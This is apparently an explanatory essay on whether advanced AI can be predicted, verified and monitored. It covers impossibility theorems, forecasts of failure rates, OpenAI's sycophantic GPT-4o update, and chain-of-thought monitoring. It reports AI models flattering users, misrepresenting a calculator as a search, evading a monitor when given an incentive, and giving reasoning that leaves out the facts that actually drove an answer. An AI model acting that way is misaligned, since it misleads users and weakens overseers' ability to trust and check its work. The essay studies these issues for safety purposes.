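If people can't understand an advanced system, they may build an AI monitor that can. Yampolskiy believes a more advanced agent can monitor a less advanced one but not the reverse, so the monitor would have to be at least as capable as the system it watches. The monitor would then be just as hard to understand and might need an even more capable monitor of its own. He worries that people could lose control of the monitor, that it could manipulate the system it watches, and that the two could push each other to become more and more capable.

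This is a real danger if a monitor has to be smarter than the system it monitors, but Yampolskiy asserts that it does without arguing for it in any detail. Checking is sometimes much easier than doing. A child can check a completed sudoku that she couldn't have solved, and a simple program can block a chatbot's payment to an unapproved account without analysing the reason for the payment. Yampolskiy quotes a similar proposal from Turchin for gatekeepers too simple to need monitoring. Such gatekeepers would be far less useful for judging whether a long, persuasive answer about pensions is misleading, because that takes a good understanding of pensions and people. Yampolskiy recommends monitors that are capable enough to analyse the system but simple enough for people to understand, but such monitors may not exist for some tasks.

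### Criticism and later statements

Published criticism of the monitorability paper is scarce. Yampolskiy's later public statements have focused more on whether people can control advanced AI than on whether they can monitor it. The description of *Don't Build Gods*, his interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, presents safe general superintelligence as mathematically impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that people will fail to foresee some capabilities.

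Yampolskiy's recent comments on prediction are more moderate. According to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he told a conference in Seoul that developers may have a general idea of what could go wrong but be unable to predict exactly how. A general idea can be enough to act on. For example, a company that knows its chatbot might mislead customers can stop it from recommending funds without predicting the words it would have used. Yampolskiy also recommended narrow AI tools, which tend to fail only within a limited task.

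Yampolskiy would probably answer that this isn't good enough for the most dangerous systems. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that safer AI is the best people can hope for, and that anything less than 100% safe is insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists the premises of a similar argument from one of his podcast interviews. Keeping advanced AI safe forever would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done with any complex software. Verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

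Small risks do add up over such a long period. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year amounts to a 63% chance over a century, and even 0.1% a year amounts to almost 10%. But imperfect monitoring could still be valuable, since reducing the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would prevent a catastrophe during the century more than half the time. The total also depends on whether the risk stays constant. If it began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. Developers can't learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, but they can reduce the risk by learning from smaller failures, as long as somebody detects and records them.

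## What the mathematical impossibility results prove

Yampolskiy supports his pessimism with computer science theorems showing that no procedure can answer certain questions for every program. Most of these theorems are sound, but they cover less than a reader might expect.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so the theorem applies to a property such as "never recommends the shares fund". It doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines of code, which anyone can check by counting.

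The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone claims to have written such a checker. A sceptic can then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever, so the checker is wrong about this program in either case.

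Suppose the pension company buys a tool that decides, for any program, whether it will ever print "Choose the shares fund". For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q with its output suppressed, then prints those words. The new program prints them only if Q stops, so the tool would reveal whether Q stops. Turing proved that no tool can do this for every Q. A similar argument shows that no tool can decide any other property that Rice's theorem covers.

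The theorem rules out a tool that is right about every program, but people can still be right about a particular one. For example, anyone can predict what a program will do if its only line prints "Good morning". A tool can also avoid all mistakes if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The company could refuse every program that gets this answer, which would keep out all the bad ones but also some good ones.

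*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a much stronger conclusion from Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, and infers that powerful enough models will be unpredictable. But a question is undecidable when no single method answers it for all of infinitely many cases, and many of those cases can still be easy. For example, an office computer can run any program that fits in its memory, and an accountant can still predict what its calculator will show for 7 × 8.

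Turing's argument also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, an inspector could find out whether it stops by waiting long enough. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest 2^80 states as a tractable limit. A billion processors, each checking a billion states a second, would need about two weeks to check them all. But a million bits of memory, far less than a phone has, allow 2^1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

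*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that finite hardware doesn't remove the theoretical limit either. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. The paper concludes that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably across all finite hardware configurations. The pension company has an easier task because it only needs to certify its chatbot on the servers it uses.

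### Robots that wait before they misbehave

Unlike the programs in Rice's theorem, robots keep interacting with their surroundings and must respond to each situation in a limited time. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, proved that for any non-trivial rule, there is still no algorithm that lets an observer determine whether an arbitrary robot with unlimited memory will always obey it. A rule is non-trivial if, roughly, some change to the actions of a robot that always obeys it would make the robot sometimes break it.

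Their proof would also work for a chatbot that gives balanced advice and, after each answer, carries out 100 more steps of a calculation. If the calculation ever finishes, the chatbot starts pushing the shares fund. It stays honest forever only if the calculation never ends, so a procedure that could identify which of these chatbots stay honest could also determine whether any given calculation ends.

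The calculation might, for example, search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, and mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 250 years without success. An inspector would have to prove the conjecture in order to prove that this chatbot would stay honest.

In practice, an inspector who found an instruction to mislead customers could reject the chatbot without considering prime numbers. This policy is sensible for ordinary code but harder to apply to a neural network, whose weights contain no readable instruction like this.

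Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also considered robots with limited memory and a module that examines two robots' programs and current data to decide whether one robot's next action toward the other obeys an ethical rule. They proved that a robot that can consult the module can make it fail. The robot runs the module on its own next message, then sends an unethical message if the module predicts an ethical one, and an ethical message if it predicts an unethical one. The proof doesn't depend on how the module works, so it applies even to a module that isn't a computer program.

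But the proof requires that the robot can consult the module and that the module always answers yes or no. The company could keep the module out of the chatbot's reach. It could also have the module read each finished message before the customer sees it, instead of predicting the message from the program. The chatbot couldn't then change the message to make the module wrong, because it would already have handed the message over.

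*Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) considers a more powerful inspector, who has the robot's program, chooses the situations in which to test it, and gives a verdict after a finite time. No such inspector can always be right, because a robot can wait for the verdict and then break the rule only if it passed. The proof assumes that the robot learns the verdict. Keeping the verdict secret would defeat this robot, but not one that behaves well for ten years and then breaks the rule. However, if machines with a fixed number of states can describe both the robot's behaviour and the rule, an algorithm can decide whether the robot always obeys.

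### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. It defines a check, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running a program R on input D will harm people. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that completes it and then does something harmful. This program harms people if and only if the calculation ends. A check that worked for every program could therefore tell whether any calculation ends, which is impossible, so no such check exists. To extend this result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the AI can run any program and can take at least one harmful action.

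The theorem's definition of containment is also strict. The control system must stop the superintelligence whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise. A sealed box that kept it from affecting anything would not meet this definition, because the box would also block everything useful. The theorem therefore shows that no control system can stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one, but it doesn't rule out locking up a superintelligence completely.

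Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but never zero. They also point out that people already run billions of programs without any proof of safety. We use phone apps every day, for example, though nobody has proved that opening one won't eventually lead to the launch of a nuclear missile. They doubt that we could be equally relaxed about a superintelligence, particularly one that learns. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is a judgement about risk and doesn't follow from the theorem.

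Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers", simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, to illustrate how hard it can be to analyse even tiny programs. In 1989, two researchers found the record holder among machines with five internal states. It runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record. No method works for machines of every size, but people did solve the five-state case completely. This took them 35 years, even though these machines are far simpler than a chatbot.

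### Choosing programs that people can check

Engineers can restrict which programs they accept. Melo and colleagues argue that engineers should build AI from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of training an arbitrary model and trying to verify it afterwards. In particular, Melo and colleagues want AI systems that always halt.

An ordinary neural network halts each time it computes an output, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all. There are about a million possible inputs of 20 bits, but for a message of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, the number of possible inputs has more than 2,400 digits.

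Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make its other properties decidable when inputs can be of any length, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program Q for n steps, and prints "shares" if Q has stopped by then and "bonds" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but it prints "shares" for some n if and only if Q eventually stops, so no procedure can decide for every program of this kind whether it ever prints "shares". The robots in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proofs also finish every response in a limited time. To make every such question decidable, engineers have to limit the inputs and memory as well.

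A more practical proposal by Melo and colleagues is to check every output with a "judge", a program that approves or rejects it. If the judge rejects an answer, the customer gets a standard reply that the judge approves. As long as the model and the judge both halt, the judge approves every answer that reaches a customer, whatever happens inside the model.

This would work well for a rule like "recommend only funds on the approved list". It would be much harder to apply to "don't mislead customers", and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn that an agent running a model in a loop may never produce a final output for the judge to check, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop.

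Alfonseca and colleagues don't think restricting the class of programs can work for a superintelligence. Engineers have formally verified software for jobs such as train scheduling, but a system that helps with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and would have to take the state of the world as its input. Yampolskiy concedes that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

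It may be impossible to build some AI systems from checkable parts alone. But people can still put simple gatekeepers around them, such as payment software that provably rejects every unapproved transfer. Even then, people must still rely on the developer's honesty, because cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that a dishonest developer can give some models backdoors that no practical test will find.

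### Predicting a more intelligent agent

Yampolskiy's 2019 proof that people can't predict a superintelligence uses contradiction rather than Rice's theorem. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

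The weak step in the argument is the inference that anyone who can predict an AI's decisions must be as intelligent as the AI. In chess, the inference is fairly convincing if you can work out a champion program's move in every position within the time limit of a game, because you could then make those moves yourself and play as well as the program. But if you needed a week to work out each move, you could predict the program perfectly and still lose on time. You could also predict every move by running a copy of the program, without being any good at chess.

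Yampolskiy could fairly reply that you and the copy together are as intelligent as the program. But his proof would then rule out only unaided prediction, and a company that wants to predict its chatbot will normally test a copy.

Even if the unpredictability proof succeeds, it shows only that people would fail to predict at least one of a superhuman AI's decisions. They may still predict others, just as a beginner can predict a chess program's move when only one is legal. The proof doesn't establish how many decisions people would fail to predict, or whether any of those would be dangerous. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Rice's theorem as proven, but lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven only with qualifications and questions the definition of "superhuman".

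Yampolskiy himself discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Chess ratings turn this kind of expectation into a number. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 91% of the available points, and someone who has never seen either of them play can calculate this from their ratings.

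Yampolskiy's proof doesn't rule out such forecasts. He writes that unpredictability limits how well statistical analysis can work, but doesn't make better-than-random analysis impossible. He also cites research by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who predicted the large-scale behaviour of some computationally irreducible processes.

However, predicting a result from an agent's skill requires knowing the agent's aim. Deep Blue's developers knew its aim because they had built it to win. If the pension company doesn't know whether training has made its chatbot better at informing customers or at pleasing them, knowing that the chatbot is highly capable won't help the company predict which fund customers will buy.

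### What watching one run can settle

In computer science, runtime monitorability is the ability to determine, by watching one run of a program for a finite time, whether the program has kept or broken a rule. Nothing that happens later can overturn the verdict. Yampolskiy's definition is quite different because it requires prediction.

If a chatbot must never send money without approval, one unapproved payment proves that it broke the rule, whatever it does afterwards, but even a thousand days without one can't prove that it will always keep the rule, because it might break it the next day. Other rules differ in whether observation can prove them kept or broken, as the table shows for a chatbot that runs indefinitely.

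| Rule for the chatbot | Can watching prove a breach? | Can watching prove that it kept the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Never send money without approval | Yes, at the first unapproved payment | No |
| Send the customer a risk warning at some point | No, it may still send one | Yes, when it sends one |
| Answer every complaint eventually | No, the answer may still come | No, another complaint may arrive |
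| Answer every complaint within 30 days | Yes, when a deadline passes | No |

Even an observer with a perfect record of a chatbot's behavior so far can never determine whether it will eventually answer every complaint. Adding a deadline makes breaches detectable, so a regulator who wants enforceable rules should include one. In 2019, Luca Aceto and colleagues worked out which rules a monitor can check under different requirements, such as having to detect every breach but not having to confirm compliance.

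Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of monitoring. No procedure can predict for every program whether it will ever make an unapproved payment, but a monitor can detect such a payment when the program attempts it, and block it. The monitor needs access to every payment and approval, and it will miss any payment that goes through an account it doesn't cover.

### Rules that require comparing runs

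Some rules are about how one run differs from another. Suppose a regulator forbids a commission from affecting the chatbot's recommendations. The log shows that the shares fund pays a commission and that the chatbot recommended it to Ruth. This log could come from a chatbot that recommends shares to everyone like Ruth, or from one that recommends shares only when they pay a commission. To find out which, an investigator has to run the chatbot with and without the commission.

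Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties and published a general theory of them in 2010. An ordinary property, P, is a set of acceptable runs. If T is the set of all runs that a system can produce, the system has the property when every one of its runs is acceptable:

T ⊆ P

A hyperproperty, H, is a set of acceptable sets of runs. The system has the hyperproperty when its runs, taken together, form one of those sets:

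T ∈ H

This lets a rule depend on how runs compare. Computer security has many such rules, such as the rule that a secret must not affect anything an outsider can see. A limit on a system's average response time over all its runs is another example, because one slow response may be acceptable if the others are fast.

"The AI changed the decision" seems to be a claim of this kind under Clarkson and Schneider's definition, although they were writing about computer systems and didn't discuss whether advice changes people's minds. We can treat Ruth and the chatbot as one system with two possible runs, one in which she reads its answer and one in which she doesn't. The AI changed her decision if she chooses differently in the two runs.

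Ruth chose shares after reading the chatbot's answer. Without the chatbot, she might have chosen shares anyway, or she might have chosen bonds. The log would be identical in both cases, so even a record of every word and click can't show on its own whether the chatbot changed her choice.

A log can sometimes rule out influence. If it shows that Ruth irrevocably bought the shares before she opened the chatbot, the chatbot's answer can't have influenced that purchase.

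An investigator cannot return Ruth to the moment before she asked the chatbot and see what she would do without it, as they could with a program. The nearest substitute is to compare her with similar people.

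## How far harmful behaviour has been foreseen in practice

The impossibility theorems show that no method can be right about every program, but the pension company only wants to know what its own next chatbot will do. Developers now have several years of results from which to judge how often they get such forecasts right.

### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Developers can predict a language model's loss very well before training it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text. It falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power and data, so they can train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model.

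However, people use a chatbot for its abilities rather than its loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, pointed out that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. It argued that the predictable loss encourages companies to build bigger models, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen once people use the models.

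Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of the surprise comes from tests that count only perfect answers. Suppose a calculation of pension charges takes ten steps, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each step right will get the final answer right 11% of the time (0.8^10). A larger model with a 95% chance on each step will succeed 60% of the time. Researchers who score only final answers see a jump from 11% to 60%, but if they scored each step they would see a rise from 80% to 95%, which they might have predicted from earlier models.

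This helps explain the jump, but the jump may still be just as dangerous. If a fraud needs ten correct steps, its success rate would jump in the same way, and the company would have a warning only if it had measured the separate steps in earlier models.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) have since checked how often such forecasts work by comparing models' scores on 46 tests from an earlier study with the models' loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tests, or 39%. On the rest, they jumped, fell as the loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

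The 39% partly reflects how researchers ran the tests. Scores on one set of common-sense questions changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a different test, one study found no trend, apparently only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

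Newer methods have small average errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's later accuracy from its earlier results. On 66 tests, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve, and it worked on families of models it had not been trained on. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the computing power used in training and the amount of text supplied with each question accurately predicted the performance of versions of Llama 2, an older open-weight model.

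An average error of two points can still hide a serious failure. If 65 forecasts missed by one point each and a 66th missed by 60, the average error would be about 1.9. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. It also cites evidence that a model's loss corresponds to its abilities as long as the training data stays the same, but this is little help to a company that changes its data between versions.

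All these forecasts also start from an existing test. They therefore don't refute Yampolskiy's reply to Schaeffer, because nobody can extend a curve for an ability that hasn't been measured.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Sometimes a company knows which failure it fears, but the failure is too rare to appear in a test. Developers typically test a chatbot on hundreds or thousands of requests, while the public may send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use results from a small test to estimate the risk when the chatbot is in public use.

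Jones and colleagues' method relies on the randomness in a chatbot's answers. A request that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one if it is sent 10,000 times. They call the chance that a request gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. It is tiny for most requests and much higher for a few, and those few often account for much of the risk.

Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows this pattern for large n, where A and k are constants:

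−log p(n) = A × n^(−k)

The method estimates A and k from the ten riskiest requests in the test, then applies the formula to a much larger n. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Suppose the pension company tests 1,000 requests that might draw out improper advice. One request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by three quarters. It should therefore be 2.25 for one request in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000, a probability of about 0.02. Among 100,000 requests, the company should expect the riskiest to produce improper advice about one time in 50, compared with one time in 1,000 for the riskiest in its test.

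Small risks also accumulate over many requests, so improper advice can become likely even if no single request is especially risky.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, where its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

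If the company forecasts 2% and could be off by a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. That range is too wide for setting an insurance premium, but it is enough to convince the company that it has something to fix before release.

The method assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will send later. But attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and ordinary customers find new uses for a more capable chatbot. Jones and colleagues didn't study such changes. They used requests written by a language model, and checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, far short of billions. As with forecasts of ability, someone also has to specify the failure before it can be forecast.

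### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, but also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experts inside the company talked to the model. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred, and how they used it.

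OpenAI's automated tests of the new version mostly looked good, and users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had only a few people's impressions to weigh against many favourable results, and it decided to release the new version.

OpenAI initially attributed the problem to a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. This probably weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the fault because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

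OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault could reach many of them over one weekend.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a new model early.

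The case only partly supports Yampolskiy. OpenAI, one of the world's leading developers, failed to foresee how its own product would behave, and conceded afterwards that it can't predict every issue. But foreseeing this behaviour didn't require understanding a superhuman mind. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Staff could have written a test for it, and some testers had noticed something was wrong.

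We also don't know how the update affected people's decisions. OpenAI described the model's answers but not how many users acted on them, and the trial measures it described mainly covered whether people liked the model and how much they used it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a flattering chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which is a reason not to guess the update's effect from the model's tone.

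### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model counts different kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with their forecast.

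OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and, retrospectively, for earlier models, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

The researchers also looked at types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult requests, did so in 7.

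For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, which takes much less work. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where it didn't. Nobody knows for certain before a release which categories will change much.

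The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to reduce. The method did better in a retrospective check on GPT-5.1, the earlier model that introduced calculator hacking. It would have revealed the behaviour before OpenAI released that model.

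OpenAI ran this study on its own models, so an independent replication would be useful. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but the forecasts were not strictly made in advance, because they included a change to the method that the researchers had made after the model's release.

Outside auditors could use a version of the method to make rough forecasts without private logs, though they would need access to the unreleased model. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations.

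Realistic conversations also help because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classed almost all examples from some traditional tests as tests, but did so for only about 5% of the simulated conversations and a similar share of real ones.

The simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Jones and colleagues' method could help with such rare failures once someone has specified them. The simulation also covers only the next reply, so it would miss a chatbot that wins a customer's trust over several weeks and then exploits it.

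It might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because reviewers would have looked for new problems in replies from ordinary conversations. But they would still have had to recognise a pleasant, agreeable answer as a fault.

### Reading a model's reasoning before it acts

To predict what a model is about to do in a particular conversation, which a forecast rate doesn't show, developers increasingly read its chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave, usually with another model's help.

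In 2025, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. First, nearly all leading models used the Transformer design, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces each token. For a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person needs paper for long division. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

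Habit is the less reliable of the two, because training could change it. But Korbak and colleagues warned that even necessary reasoning might leave out the part that matters. They also thought the opportunity to monitor written reasoning could disappear. If training rewards only correct results, the writing might drift away from ordinary language. If training rewards reasoning for looking good, a model might learn to hide its intentions. New designs might also let models do long reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

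*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early measurements, which were mixed. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that monitors were highly reliable at catching models that cheated on coding tasks. Another group had mixed results with models that deliberately did badly on tests. Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed that monitoring fails when a model has already reached its answer internally and writes the reasoning to justify it. They found monitoring worked almost perfectly when the model needed the written reasoning.

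In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues showed that this isn't always so. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, patients' records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They considered only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without written reasoning. They removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared many runs with that fact to many without it.

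The researchers used the model's accuracy with and without the fact to calculate the smallest share of correct answers that must have depended on the fact. They used the same formula as for the lower limit on the probability of necessity. If the model is right in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, that share is (50 − 40) / 50, or 20%.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Yet the written reasoning almost never gave either fact as a reason for the answer, although it often began by repeating the patient's details. Another language model labelled which facts the reasoning had used, and the researchers agreed with at least 93% of the labels they checked in each dataset.

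Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry seems to have worked through the model's reasoning without appearing in it. Bürger and colleagues kept reasoning that the model had written without either fact, and inserted the fact only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

The model resembles the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, who explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position. As with a trial on people, the method can't show which answers the fact influenced.

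These were harmless medical questions, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a leading model planning something dangerous. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when misbehaviour requires many consecutive steps of dedicated reasoning, as a break-in might. A commission that tilts a chatbot towards one fund seems more like the patient's sex, since the commission could affect every sentence a little without needing a plan. Reading the reasoning may therefore be a poor way to find the kind of influence Ruth suspects.

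### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra

Monitoring can also become less effective from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed account in which OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

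*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI measured how much incriminating information Astra's chain of thought contained when it misbehaved, both under normal conditions and when given an incentive to avoid detection. With the incentive, Astra sometimes went undetected. OpenAI emphasises that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in unrelated text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

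Part of the evidence for that improvement is a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if a monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, fewer flags can also mean that it detects a smaller share of the misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80, while Astra misbehaved in 80 and the monitor flagged 40. Flags would have halved, although misbehaviour fell by only a fifth. This possibility isn't a reason to dismiss the result, because OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), amended six days after the release, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

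Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, a looped Transformer. It passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything. The experts Fortune quotes were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company to lead the industry toward a shared standard. Korbak and co-authors, including Kokotajlo, had warned about new designs the year before.

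### Which predictions have worked

Developers have been most successful at predicting averages, such as a model's loss. They can often predict its scores on established tests too, though some abilities still appear suddenly. If people keep using the model in much the same way, developers can also estimate how often a known kind of misbehaviour will occur, usually to within a factor of about two if it is common and often to within a factor of ten if it is rare.

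Forecasts have been much worse when nobody was measuring the behaviour, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, or when the conditions of use differed from the test. No forecast by OpenAI stopped its agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. A model's written reasoning might reveal a particular plan in time, but it is informative for some tasks, misleading for others, and apparently getting harder to use.

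This record fits the moderate version of Yampolskiy's claim, that nobody can be sure of foreseeing every dangerous behaviour, but it counts against the idea that developers can foresee nothing useful. It can't settle what will happen with systems far more capable than people, because every forecast so far concerns models that people could test and at least partly understand.

Nearly all of these forecasts are also about what a model will write or do, not how its users will respond. The pension company might estimate quite accurately how often its next chatbot will play down the risk of the shares fund, but it would need an experiment on people to predict how many customers will buy the fund as a result.

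## What arms control verification offers for AI

Arms control verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping an agreement. This is harder than testing one's own chatbot, because a company usually wants to find the faults, while a government that has secretly broken a treaty wants inspectors to find nothing. Arms control experts have worked on this problem for decades, and several researchers now want to adapt their methods to AI agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

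### How inspectors check nuclear material

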